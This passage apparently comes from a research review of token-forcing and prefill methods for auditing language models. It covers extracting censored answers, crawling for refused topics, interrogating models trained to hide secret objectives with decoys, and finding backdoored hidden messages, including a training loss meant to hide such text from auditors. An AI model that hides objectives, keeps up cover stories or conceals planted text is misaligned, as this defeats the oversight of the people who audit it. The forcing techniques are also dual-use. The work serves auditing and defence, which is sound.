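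The researchers had a model write 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Tibet and COVID. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, using ten to tune their methods and the other 90 to test them. Because this selection scored refusals halfway between false and true answers, the set favours questions that produce falsehoods. The methods might rank differently on questions that the models always refuse.

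Each question has a list of facts that a good answer could mention. For a question about symbols used to remember the events of 4 June 1989, the list includes candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue. GPT-4.1 mini answered every question 20 times, and a fact made the list only if it appeared at least three times and passed a check by another model. This produced over 1,500 facts, whose reliability depends on both models.

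They sampled ten replies per question for each method. A judge model scored each reply's honesty from 0 to 100, based on its accuracy and completeness. For the second measure, they pooled the ten replies and counted a fact as recovered if the replies stated it correctly more often than they contradicted it.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: honesty score | Qwen3-32B: facts recovered | Qwen3-VL-8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL-8B: facts recovered |
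|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 42.8 | 68.8% | 17.2 | 26.5% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 76.1% | 19.8 | 26.9% |
| User-turn completion | 37.9 | 53.6% | 15.5 | 18.4% |
| Prefilled reply | 53.4 | 77.4% | 23.1 | 36.7% |
| Plain next-token completion | 62.9 | 85.1% | 34.8 | 60.9% |
| Sixteen example answers | 66.1 | 85.9% | 25.8 | 49.7% |
| Honesty training | 52.0 | 77.3% | 40.2 | 73.2% |
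| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 97.8% | 94.0 | 97.8% |

A prefilled reply helped both models only moderately. One reason is that the stems turned the question into the start of a statement without adding information. When the stem was that policies in Xinjiang had reportedly affected Uyghur cultural traditions, Qwen3-32B continued by mentioning controversial measures under government programmes for national unity and poverty alleviation. This completes the sentence while mostly keeping to the official account. A stem about a historical event can have many correct completions, including the censored version, whereas a stem for a secret word can have only one.

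Prefills had an additional disadvantage on Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers turned off written reasoning for these tests, but this model was not trained to reply without it and produced it anyway.

User-turn completion, the best method for the artificial secrets, did worse here than asking normally. Qwen3-VL-8B stopped after a few words, which is enough to reveal a gender but not to describe an event. Qwen3-32B usually finished the user's message and then wrote the assistant's reply, which was still censored.

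The sixteen example answers were the model's own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, placed in the conversation before the sensitive question. Random chat also raised the honesty score notably, so a long conversation may weaken the censorship regardless of its content. The score started to fall at 32 examples.

The researchers also tried honesty training, which fine-tunes a model on conversations in which an assistant admits whether its last answer was honest. This recovered the most facts from Qwen3-VL-8B. The training data was unrelated to the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. It is less clear that the focus on honesty was responsible, because training on a standard set of chat examples also made the answers more truthful. Training on the same chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek's model had little effect. The original answers came from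 a Western model, and Casademunt and colleagues suggest that they may have passed on some of that model's values.

### Why plain text can beat a prefill

In next-token completion, the model receives text without the special tokens that mark the user's and assistant's turns, and it continues the text like any other document. Casademunt and colleagues wrote their prompt as a short case study of a censored chatbot. It contained the question, an evasive answer, a comment that a more objective system would have answered differently, and a label introducing the reply of an "Unbiased AI".

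A prefill fixes the opening of the reply but keeps the chat format around it. Post-training uses that format, so its markers may make censored text more likely. The defence that inserts an assistant marker partway through an answer relies on a similar effect. Without the markers, the next-token distribution may be closer to what the model learned from ordinary documents, which include uncensored accounts.

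The case study also has the model continue the words of a different system, which the text has described as unbiased. Some completions still contained false statements, but often as examples of what the censored chatbot would have written.

The experiment does not separate the effect of format from that of content, since the plain text differed from the prefills in both. The researchers also tried a stem inside the chat format that promised the true account of what had happened. On the ten tuning questions, it did no better than rephrasing the question, which suggests that format matters. Length also contributes, since the plain completions were much longer than the prefilled replies and had more room for facts.

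Plain completion and example answers, the best methods that need no access to weights or activations, also worked on three larger models. The table shows the share of facts recovered from ten replies.

| Model | Ordinary question | Plain next-token completion | Sixteen example answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 86.7% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 91.7% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 80.5% | 67.2% |

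DeepSeek-R1's honesty score rose from 15.3 to 82.6 with plain completion and to 76.9 with example answers. Qwen3.5's score rose from 27.1 to 75.6 and 50.5, respectively. These models normally reason before they reply, and plain completion skips that step, which may account for part of the difference. Other researchers have forced the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning instead.

Asking the same question repeatedly is a reasonable substitute for plain completion when a censored model still gives true answers fairly often, but a poor one when true answers are rare. For Qwen3-32B, ten ordinary replies together recovered 68.8 percent of the facts, while a single plain completion mentioned 53.5 percent on average. For DeepSeek-R1, ten ordinary replies together recovered only 26.1 percent, while a single plain completion mentioned 61.8 percent.

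No method removed all the falsehoods. Even with plain completion, 5.6 percent of DeepSeek-R1's replies contradicted at least one fact, not much more than GPT-4.1 mini's 3.9 percent. Plain completion also requires an open-weight model or one of the few commercial interfaces that accept text without the chat format.

### Training a model to report on itself

A developer who can change a model's weights can also train it to answer honestly when questioned. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 this way on only 770 short examples. In each one, the model answers a school-level question correctly or incorrectly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. The examples contain no secrets or hidden objectives.

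The researchers then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective in its instructions. In one task, it had to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly favouring American Airlines, even though that airline's flights were far more expensive. The instructions also told it to keep the objective confidential. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had been pursuing a secret objective.

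They scored the answers with the F1 measure, which combines precision (the share of admissions that were true) and recall (the share of hidden objectives that the model admitted to):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective and scored 0, while the trained version scored 0.98. At most 1 percent of the trained version's answers were false admissions.

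Li and colleagues also split each objective into three details, such as the name of the airline, and counted a detail as found if it came up in at least half of ten interrogations. Across the four tasks, the interrogations drew out between 28 and 100 percent of the details from the trained model and none from the original model. Each interrogation began with a multiple-choice question and moved on to open ones. This order mattered because once an answer had revealed an objective, the model's later answers tended to stay consistent with it. A forced opening relies on the same tendency.

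The abstract also reports 0 percent for prefills, which makes forcing look less effective than it is. OpenAI's interface does not let users start a reply for the model to finish, so the researchers inserted a complete earlier reply in which the model admits to a secret objective, then asked about the details. A real prefill on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 100 percent of the details in all four tasks. Claude also revealed more than OpenAI's model without any prefill, up to 40 percent, so the two results are not directly comparable.

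Training did work better than prefilling against cover stories. In some runs, the instructions also gave the model an innocent decoy objective to mention if it came under suspicion. Claude then mentioned the decoy in nearly every prefilled interrogation, and the share of true details fell by 40 to 48 percent in three of the four tasks. A stem such as "My secret objective is" can be completed with either the decoy or the true objective. The trained GPT-4.1 mentioned the decoy in 10 to 32 percent of interrogations and, in three of the four tasks, revealed as many true details as it had without the decoy.

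Some of the gain may come from the model becoming less obedient to its system instructions, which included keeping the secret. After training, it followed system instructions over a conflicting user request 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely to be the main cause, but they recommend tests in which honesty does not require breaking an instruction. All the objectives were given in the model's input, so the results may not apply to objectives it acquired in training.

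Training also changes the model being investigated. To avoid this, the researchers had a trained copy answer questions about tasks that the original GPT-4.1 had done. The F1 score fell only to 0.90, but the copy was no longer robust to decoys on every task.

### Reading the probabilities without forcing anything

An auditor can also look for traces of training in the next-token distributions themselves. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned model with the version before fine-tuning as both read ordinary web text. At each position, they calculate the change in every token's logit:

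Δ(token) = logit in the fine-tuned model − logit in the original model

At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, the researchers record the 100 tokens whose logits increased most after fine-tuning, then rank tokens by how often they were recorded. A model fine-tuned on cake recipes may raise the logit of "cake" slightly even in a news article. The increase is usually far too small to affect what the model writes, but it shows up when counted over 30,000 positions.

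One case study applied the method to a Llama 3.3 70B model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score an AI's answers during training. Those researchers had then trained the model again to hide the beliefs. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. "Kotlin", a programming language, ranked fifth. "Chocolate" ranked eighth, and one of the beliefs was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. A different set of texts, in several languages, produced words for colours, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish.

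These results are only clues. "Chocolate" shows that the subject came up in training, but it does not reveal the belief. Someone who already has the list of 52 beliefs can also match tokens to it more easily than an auditor. Some of the matches are loose, such as "math" for a belief about reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult. The same ranking also contains digits and everyday words like "for" and "with".

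Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a secret-word model from earlier work by members of Cywiński's team. The word was "smile", and the top tokens included "selfies", "photographers" and "emojis". Training had taught the model to avoid the word but had raised the logits of related ones. An auditor can therefore use the method where stems fail, guessing the word from related ones even if the model never completes a sentence with it.

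Kocher and colleagues recommend the method as one of the first steps in an audit, and its output could help an auditor decide which questions to ask and which stems to try. It needs only logits, not activations, but it needs them from the model both before and after fine-tuning. Outside auditors can therefore use it mainly on open-weight models whose developers have also published the earlier version.

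## Searching for refused topics and hidden text

An auditor who suspects that a model is hiding the user's gender can write a stem about gender, but one who wants to find every subject the model refuses to discuss can't tell which stems to write. One disclosure is not enough, because the search has to cover many subjects, including some the auditor would never have thought of. Text that someone has planted in a model during training poses a similar problem, because the auditor knows neither the text nor the prompt that triggers it.

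### Forced reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, in January 2025. R1 writes its reasoning between two markers before it replies. When users asked about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, it typically replied that it wasn't sure how to approach such questions and suggested talking about mathematics or coding. Rager and Bau (2025), in *Auditing AI Bias*, placed the words "I know this" directly after the opening marker. The model then wrote a detailed account of the protests and their suppression. This technique, called forced reasoning, prefills the model's reasoning instead of its reply.

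Rager and Bau also forced the model to begin a list with a reminder to avoid sensitive topics and not to mention the following points, followed by the number 1. In English, the model listed seven subjects. The question had already named the first, the Tiananmen protests, but the model supplied the other six, including Falun Gong and Tibetan independence. In Chinese, the same opening produced five general entries about misconduct involving the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

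As with any stem, the model may have made up entries in the list. Rager and Bau cautioned that they did not yet understand the causal connection between the lists and the model's behaviour.

### The Iterated Prefill Crawler

Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, turned the forced list into a search that checks every entry. Their Iterated Prefill Crawler works like a web crawler, which follows the links on each page to find more pages:

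1. The software picks a random term from a list of seeds, which at first contains only "a sensitive topic", and asks the model about it.
2. It forces an opening such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes", followed by the number 1, and the model continues the list.
3. It keeps only the first ten items, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
4. It translates Chinese items into English and removes any whose embeddings are too similar to those of earlier terms.
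5. For each new term, the model writes six requests for help with that subject and then answers them without a forced opening. The term counts as refused if the model declines to write or answer at least three of the six.
6. Refused terms join the list of seeds, and the cycle starts again.

Using terms from the model's lists as new seeds keeps the search from repeating itself. Suppose the seed "a sensitive topic" always leads to the same ten terms. Forcing that list 100 times would still give only ten terms, and extending it would mostly add repeats. But if each term then leads to a list with two new ones, the next two rounds add 20 and 40 terms, for a total of 70 terms from 31 short lists. Recoding-Decoding also varies the model's input, but it uses random nouns instead of words from the model's own lists. An auditor can also steer the search towards one field by choosing the first seeds.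 However, the search will miss any refused topic that no list leads to.

The fifth step removes invented entries. At first, Rager and colleagues inserted each term into a fixed question, such as what the model thought of it. This worked for subjects like fraud but missed refusals that depend on the form of a request. For example, a model that declines incomplete requests may still discuss them as a subject. Rager and colleagues solved this by having the model write realistic requests instead.

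Six requests are still a small sample. If a model refuses 30 percent of requests on a topic, and each refusal is independent, the topic has about a 26 percent chance of counting as refused. If the model refuses 50 percent, the crawl has about a 34 percent chance of missing the topic. Two crawls of the same model can therefore give different results for borderline topics.

After the crawl, a language model groups the refused terms into broader topics because the raw terms are messy. For example, in one crawl of Llama 3.3 70B, the software mistranslated a Chinese entry about Trojan malware, so the list included a refusal to provide information about horses.

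### What the crawls found

Rager and colleagues tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B because its refusals are known: its developers have published its safety training data, which covers 36 topics. With a budget of 1,000 prompts, the crawler found 30 of the topics (83 percent). Simply asking the model what it refuses found 28 (77 percent) and needed fewer prompts. These counts come from the paper's table. The abstract reports 31 topics for the crawler, but the table adds up to 30, which matches the 83 percent.

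The crawler's lead of two topics is weak evidence that it works better. Tulu evidently describes its own restrictions well enough when asked that forcing adds little. Both methods found every topic in categories such as privacy and misinformation but missed some requests that treat the model as a person, such as asking it to describe a dream.

The crawler had a much clearer advantage on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 70B that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output. Direct questions brought up subjects that most models refuse, such as fraud and weapons. Only the crawler found that the model also refused requests about Taiwan, Tibet, Xinjiang, human rights, protests, censorship and the Chinese political system. Llama 3.3 did not refuse these topics, which suggests the refusals came from DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

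The direct questions used neither seeds nor a forced opening, so this comparison does not show which of the two made the difference. A test on a 70-billion-parameter model from the company Perplexity comes closer, because the researchers tried the same list-opening words in several positions. They found 16 of 17 topic groups when the words were placed at the start of the model's reasoning. When the words came at the end of the user's message, where they were only part of the prompt, the researchers missed gambling, substance abuse, commercial content and national security, among others. This suggests that forcing itself helps, although the best position missed historical events in China, which some of the other positions found.

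The crawler also worked on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic that accepted prefills. The researchers instructed Haiku to reason between two tags and prefilled the start of that reasoning. Haiku refused requests about cyberattacks and fraud but none of the topics related to Chinese politics. Outsiders can't repeat this on the newer Anthropic models that reject prefills, and Rager and colleagues note on their project page that OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's interfaces did not support prefills either.

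The most unexpected result came from R1 1776, a version of R1 that Perplexity retrained to remove Chinese political censorship and then released. According to the model's information page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity checked it on a fixed set of more than 1,000 examples. Rager and colleagues crawled the 70-billion-parameter version twice, once with its weights stored at the usual 16-bit precision and once with them rounded to 8 bits to save memory. The 8-bit model refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit model refused none of them.

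A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public interface had been running the 8-bit form, while tests during development had used the other form. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found no censored replies when they sent R1 1776 some 10,000 sensitive prompts through Perplexity's interface, though they may have sent them after the fix.

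Rager and colleagues present this as a success for open-ended search over fixed tests, but the 8-bit form refused even a plain request to explain Tiananmen Square, which any fixed test of Chinese censorship would probably include. Perplexity's main mistake was testing a different form of the model from the one it deployed. Its old test might have revealed the problem just as well if run on the deployed form.

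### Thought suppression

When DeepSeek-R1-70B refused, it usually skipped its reasoning, so the marker that closes the reasoning came immediately after the one that opens it. Rager and colleagues call this thought suppression. They examined 300 replies from a crawl, half of them refusals. The reasoning was empty in 96 percent of the refusals, but only 60 percent of the replies with empty reasoning were refusals.

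These percentages imply that about 144 of the 150 refusals had no reasoning, but neither did about 96 of the 150 other replies. Some of those 96 were short answers to harmless questions, and others were longer statements of the official Chinese position. An empty reasoning section is therefore a sign of a possible refusal, but a poor way to identify one.

Skipping the reasoning is rarely enough to make the model refuse, at least for harmless requests. Rager and colleagues took 100 harmless requests that the model normally answered and forced the reasoning section to be empty. The model refused only three, including a question about types of tea.

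They also looked for a smaller effect in the logits of "Sorry", a common first word of refusals, and "Okay", which served as a reference. They measured both just after the end of the reasoning and calculated

S = [logit(Sorry) − logit(Okay)] with empty reasoning / [logit(Sorry) − logit(Okay)] with normal reasoning

The result was 3.43, with a margin of 1.21, and they interpret any value above 1 as a greater tendency to refuse. That interpretation holds only if both differences are positive. For harmless requests, "Okay" might well have the higher logit in both cases, for example by 1 with normal reasoning and 3.43 with none. The ratio would still be 3.43, but the model would have become less likely to refuse. The count of three refusals is easier to interpret.

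Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, found the same pattern in three smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They tested the models on 1,455 politically sensitive prompts, 513 harmful ones and 500 harmless ones. The first three numeric columns show how often each model skipped its reasoning.

| Model | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Sensitive prompts | Sensitive prompts refused |
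|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 3.0% | 2.0% | 59.8% | 25.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 2.4% | 5.1% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 1.6% | 2.9% | 74.8% | 43.6% |

The models skipped their reasoning in at least 95 percent of refusals on sensitive prompts, but in under 20 percent of refusals on harmful ones. Political censorship therefore seems to work differently from ordinary safety training in these models.

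Whether the model skips its reasoning depends on the token after the opening marker. A single line break leads to normal reasoning, while a double line break leads straight to the closing marker. An auditor with access to the next-token distribution can compare the probabilities of these two tokens without generating a reply. DeepSeek noted that R1 models tend to skip their reasoning on certain queries, which can make their answers worse. It recommends starting every output with the opening marker and a single line break, which is a form of token forcing.

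### Censorship without a refusal

Naseh and colleagues tested how much forced reasoning changes the full R1 model's answers. They collected 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three other models did not treat as harmful. The second condition excludes ordinary safety refusals. It was needed because many prompts in an existing collection on sensitive Chinese topics asked for something harmful, and OpenAI's o3-mini also refused about 83 percent of that collection.

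They started R1's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", which is how it often begins on harmless questions. If no reasoning followed, the software added another copy of the phrase and tried again. R1 then produced both reasoning and a full answer for 97.86 percent of the prompts. Of the other 215 prompts, R1 still refused 13 immediately, and for 202 it reasoned first and then declined or gave a stock reply.

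Forcing R1 to reason removed most of the censorship, while forcing R1-70B not to reason caused hardly any refusals on harmless subjects. These results are compatible because reasoning matters only when the model has been trained to give a stock answer, which it has not for harmless questions. When the model writes facts about a protest in its reasoning, they become part of the input for its reply and make a stock answer less likely.

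The 97.86 percent is the share of answers that were no longer censored, whether or not they were accurate. Naseh and colleagues also compared the forced answers with those of R1 1776. GPT-4.1 judged the forced answer more accurate in 58 percent of comparisons, and OpenAI's o3 in 62.5 percent. Forcing therefore did at least as well as retraining by this measure, though both answers in a comparison could still be wrong.

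In the same data, only 2.7 percent of R1's censored replies were explicit refusals. The other 97.3 percent were stock statements, such as the claim that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times. This limits the crawler, because a test that counts refusals would miss these statements, and Rager and colleagues acknowledge that they focused on refusals. In Cyberey and Evans' experiment, between 33 and 44 percent of sensitive prompts led to a reply with neither reasoning nor a refusal phrase.

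Other Chinese models also evade questions without refusing, so *Refusal Steering* (2025) uses a judge model with twelve categories of refusal instead of searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". Noels et al. (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compared 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia in six languages. They found censorship in all three groups, usually either hard (such as refusals) or soft (such as omissions), but rarely both. A better crawler would find terms the same way but check the content of the answers instead of testing for refusals. This check requires a reliable source of facts, like the lists that Casademunt and colleagues compiled for their censored models.

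Findings on the smaller models also differ. Naseh and colleagues sent their 10,030 prompts to six models trained on R1's output, including the three that Cyberey and Evans studied, and found censorship in at most 0.3 percent of replies. The gap may be partly due to the different prompts, and possibly also to how the outputs began. If Naseh and colleagues followed DeepSeek's advice and started each output with a single line break after the marker, they would have switched off thought suppression before the test began. Neither team tested this explanation, but it is a reason for audits to record exactly which tokens come before the first one the model chooses.

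Even a confirmed refusal does not show whether the developer intended it. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan. The model then censored 95.5 percent of 200 new questions about Taiwan. It also censored more replies on other Chinese topics, although none of the 30 replies concerned them. A crawler would list all these topics without distinguishing the ones in the training data from the ones censored by accident.

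The crawler also works only if the model can name what it refuses. A model can consistently refuse a type of request without having learned to describe it as forbidden, and then no forced list will include it.

### Trying every token to find planted text

The search can be more mechanical when the target is a fixed piece of text. Developers sometimes fine-tune a model to output a secret phrase, called a fingerprint, in response to a secret trigger, so they can later prove that a copy of the model is theirs. The same method can hide a message in a model for someone else to retrieve. Guessing the trigger is impractical because it could be any sequence of characters.

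Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages*, search for the hidden text directly. Their method, Unconditional Token Forcing, gives the model only the marker that begins any text and one forced token, without a question or chat format. It repeats this for every token in the vocabulary, which took an hour and a half on a single graphics processor for a model based on Llama 2 7B.

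The first token of the hidden text can be very unlikely even though the rest is very likely to follow it, like "Build" in the rainy-afternoon example. An empty prompt then almost never produces the text, but forcing the first token can. This fits earlier research, which tried an empty prompt without success.

The software finds hits in two stages. It first uses greedy decoding to generate a short continuation from each token, and keeps the continuations with the highest average token probability. Most of these are common fragments from the original training data, such as the beginning of a JavaScript function. It then extends them to 50 tokens and looks for repetition. In the main test, three tokens led to repeated words, but only the first token of the fingerprint, the Japanese word for hedgehog, led to a single word repeated over and over, separated only by punctuation.

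The fingerprint emerged with high probability from all six models that Hoscilowicz and colleagues tested, but only two repeated it endlessly. For the other four, an auditor would have to pick out the fingerprint from ordinary memorised text, which is harder for someone who doesn't already know it. The method also depends on the auditor's access to the model. The fingerprint appeared once, followed by unrelated text, when the researchers placed the forced token in the model's reply within the usual chat format, and did not appear at all when they typed the token as a normal user message.

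Forcing never revealed the triggers, even when the researchers supplied a trigger's first token. They suggest that fine-tuning raises the probability of the hidden text but has little effect on the probability of the trigger. An auditor can therefore recover a model's hidden text without finding the trigger that makes the model output it.

Planted text can escape this search by accident. If a hidden message begins with "This is a", greedy decoding may follow a more common sentence with the same opening. Someone who plants text can also create such a detour deliberately. In the researchers' example, the hidden text is "Zurek steganography uses LLMs", and żurek is a Polish soup. They train the model to produce the full text after the trigger but to continue a bare "Zurek" with "is the best soup". One version of this training minimises

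L = L_trigger + α × Σ P(hₜ | h₁, …, hₜ₋₁)²

The first term is small when the model produces the hidden text after the trigger. The sum is over the tokens h of the hidden text with no trigger before them, and it is small when each token is unlikely to follow the one before it. The weight α balances the two.

An auditor could find the hidden text by searching for tokens with unusually low probability, so the final version keeps each protected token out of both the 100 most probable and the 100 least probable candidates. For a hidden text of 40 words, protecting the first five tokens was enough to defeat the extraction methods known at the time. Even if an auditor forced the correct first token and then tried the top 100 candidates at each of the next four positions, none of the 100 million continuations would contain the text.

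## What a forced answer proves

When researchers forced the right first token, a model printed the fingerprint that someone had trained into it. That test only had to show that the text was in the model. Auditors usually want to conclude more from a forced answer, and they may take it to support any of three claims:

- The model can produce this text.
- The model represents the text as true, meaning that it relies on the same information in other answers.
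- The model would produce the text with nothing forced.

A forced answer can support one of these claims without supporting the others. The user-gender models that Cywiński and colleagues trained rely on the user's gender but seldom state it unless forced. Conversely, the censored Qwen3-32B often gave false answers without being forced, but usually labelled those answers false when shown them again.

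### What the model adds to the forced words

The claim that a model can produce a text is almost uninformative by itself, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. A model could therefore produce any text, given enough samples and software that doesn't cut off unlikely tokens. The claim becomes informative when the text is fairly probable after an opening that does not already contain it.

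A forced answer shows what a model can produce only in the parts that go beyond the forced words. In Recoding-Decoding, the noun "SKY" and the stem "Tib" led to Tibetan sky burials. The software had arguably supplied both Tibet and the sky, but the model added the burials. An auditor therefore learns very little from a stem that contains the suspected answer and leaves the model to agree.

### A war in the wrong century

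Concluding that a model represents its answer as true also requires assuming that the continuation reflects what the model has learned about the world, not just which words usually follow the opening. The main objection to this assumption is that language models continue fiction, jokes and mistakes as fluently as facts.

In the 18th-century history example from Luo and colleagues, the forced token "Second" led Llama 2 to answer with the Second Sino-Japanese War of 1937 to 1945. This is more likely because few famous historical subjects begin with "Second" than because the model represents the war as an 18th-century event. The forced token conflicted with the date in the prompt and had more influence on the next words. The answer shows that Llama 2 can name the war. To find out when the model dates it, someone would have to ask in a new conversation.

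A forced answer can still be evidence of something the model represents as true, provided the model also uses that information in unforced answers. The user-gender models did this when they answered ordinary questions that depended on the user's gender. Success on a wider range of questions, especially on subjects left out of the training data, would make it less plausible that the models had learned many separate habits instead of a single fact about the user.

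### What a comparison model would say

Even a model with no secret will complete a stem such as "My secret is:", so the auditor needs to force the same stem on a comparison model that lacks the suspected knowledge.

Suppose an auditor suspects that someone has trained a travel assistant to promote autumn holidays and hide the preference. The auditor forces the stem "The season I secretly favour is". Model organisms with this preference complete it with "autumn" 60 percent of the time. Before the test, the auditor thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the assistant has the preference. If the assistant then says "autumn", the new probability is

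P(preference | "autumn") = 0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × f)

where f is how often comparison models without the preference say "autumn".

| Comparison models that say "autumn" | Probability of a hidden preference after one "autumn" |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.8% |
| 5% | 57.1% |
| 0.5% | 93.0% |

The hit rate is 60 percent in every row, but the answer provides almost no evidence in the first row and strong evidence in the last. Repeating the stem measures the assistant's own rate more precisely, but a precise 60 percent is still weak evidence if comparison models say "autumn" 55 percent of the time.

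In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced the openings of models' replies to harmful requests and then asked, "Did anyone tamper with your response?" Three Qwen models nearly always answered no, whether or not anyone had forced the opening. Their answers therefore carried no information about forcing, and don't show that the models accepted the forced replies as their own.

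The best comparison is the same model before the training being studied, because models from different developers differ in many other ways. Cywiński and colleagues used this control for the tools that read activations. Except in the encoded-instruction case, readings from the original models did not help the auditor and sometimes misled it. The female and male versions of the user-gender model also serve as controls for each other.

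### Stems that presuppose the opposite

An auditor should also try several stems, including some that assume the opposite answer. If a model completes "I can tell the user is a woman because" and "I can tell the user is a man because" equally easily, neither completion is strong evidence of what the model represents. Small changes in wording also matter, as the ten gender stems showed.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested what happens when inserted text contradicts a model's usual answer. They wrote 1,527 harmless questions with two options, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text that argued for one of the options and let the model continue.

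When Claude Opus 4.5 was given inserted reasoning for an option it normally rejected, it moved away from that option in 48.6 percent of cases. Across the eight models tested, the odds of abandoning the inserted position were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when it contradicted the model's usual choice as when it agreed. An answer that a model gives after inserted text arguing against it is therefore better evidence than one given after text arguing for it. But Opus 4.5 went along with the opposing text about half the time, so inserted text can also easily produce an answer that a model would normally reject.

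The two remaining checks don't involve forcing. The first is to verify facts in an independent source, since a model can represent a falsehood as true. The second is to retest the behaviour with ordinary prompts, as the Iterated Prefill Crawler does for every topic on its forced lists. A short retest can only rule out common behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in 1 percent of replies, an auditor needs about 300 samples for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026).

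### Multiplying the probabilities

Whether a model would produce a forced answer without forcing depends on how likely it is to reach the forced opening by itself. Even an improbable opening can matter in practice, because popular models answer an enormous number of queries. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that an output with a probability of one in a million will appear about once a day if a model receives a million such queries daily. An answer with a far lower natural probability may never reach a user.

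If the interface shows token probabilities, an auditor can multiply those of the forced tokens to find how often the model would write them without forcing. Suppose three forced tokens have probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The model would then write this opening in 0.9 percent of replies. If the answer follows the opening 40 percent of the time, the model would give the answer with this opening in 0.36 percent of replies. For a model that reasons before it replies, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning, so the auditor has to average over many samples of it.

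Cooper and colleagues used this multiplication to study how likely models are to reproduce text they have memorised. They gave Llama 1 13B a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and computed the probability of the exact continuation, which was 0.1431, or about one reply in seven. This took a single run of the model over the known text, without sampling. Greedy decoding would have missed the exact continuation because it produced a slightly different version.

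### Why one path gives a lower bound

The probability of one path is a lower bound on the probability of the answer, because other paths may lead to the same place:

P(answer) = Σ P(text) over all texts that give the answer ≥ P(any one of those texts)

In the rainy-afternoon example, an auditor who measured only the route through "Build" would get 0.0063 instead of 0.0084, missing the forts that follow "Read" and "Watch".

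The gap can be much larger for long answers. Besides the exact *Gatsby* text, Cooper and colleagues found two nearly identical versions with probabilities of 0.1477 and 0.0671. The three have a combined probability of 0.3579, and there may be other close versions. There are too many candidates to check them all, because a 50-token continuation with a vocabulary of 32,000 has over a trillion versions that differ from the original in at most two tokens.

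In some cases, the exact text had a probability of zero while its near-copies together had more than 0.85. This can happen because the software kept only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a single token outside the top 40 ruled out the exact text. Natural probability therefore also depends on the sampling settings, and an auditor should use the deployed model's settings.

To get a better lower bound, Cooper and colleagues keep the 20 or so most probable partial texts at each step, extend them all, and add up the probabilities of the finished texts that are close enough to the target. For one passage with a probability of about 0.01, this search found 89.4 percent of the probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as 20 samples. It works well for memorised text, where the probability is concentrated in a few similar versions. An idea such as a blanket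 fort can appear in thousands of unrelated sentences, so the same search would probably miss more of them.

### Sampling with corrections

Forced openings can estimate the whole probability if the auditor corrects for how often each one would occur naturally. Suppose the auditor forces "Read", "Watch" and "Build" in a third of the runs each. A run that ends in a fort then counts as the opening's natural probability divided by one third, which is 1.8 for "Read", 0.9 for "Watch" and 0.027 for "Build". Every other run counts as zero. The expected average is

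⅓ × (1.8 × 0.002 + 0.9 × 0.003 + 0.027 × 0.7) = 0.0084

which is the natural probability. Leaving out "Bake" and "Map" does no harm here, but only because they never lead to a fort. The estimate can also be noisy. With 100 runs per opening, there is about a 60 percent chance that no fort appears after "Read" or "Watch", which would leave an estimate of around 0.0063.

This is a simple case of importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. Angell and colleagues use it to estimate how often a model answers a harmful request. They alter the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. They can also use the altered model for only the first tokens and let the original write the rest, which is close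 to forcing an opening. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have needed 10 to 20 times as many samples.

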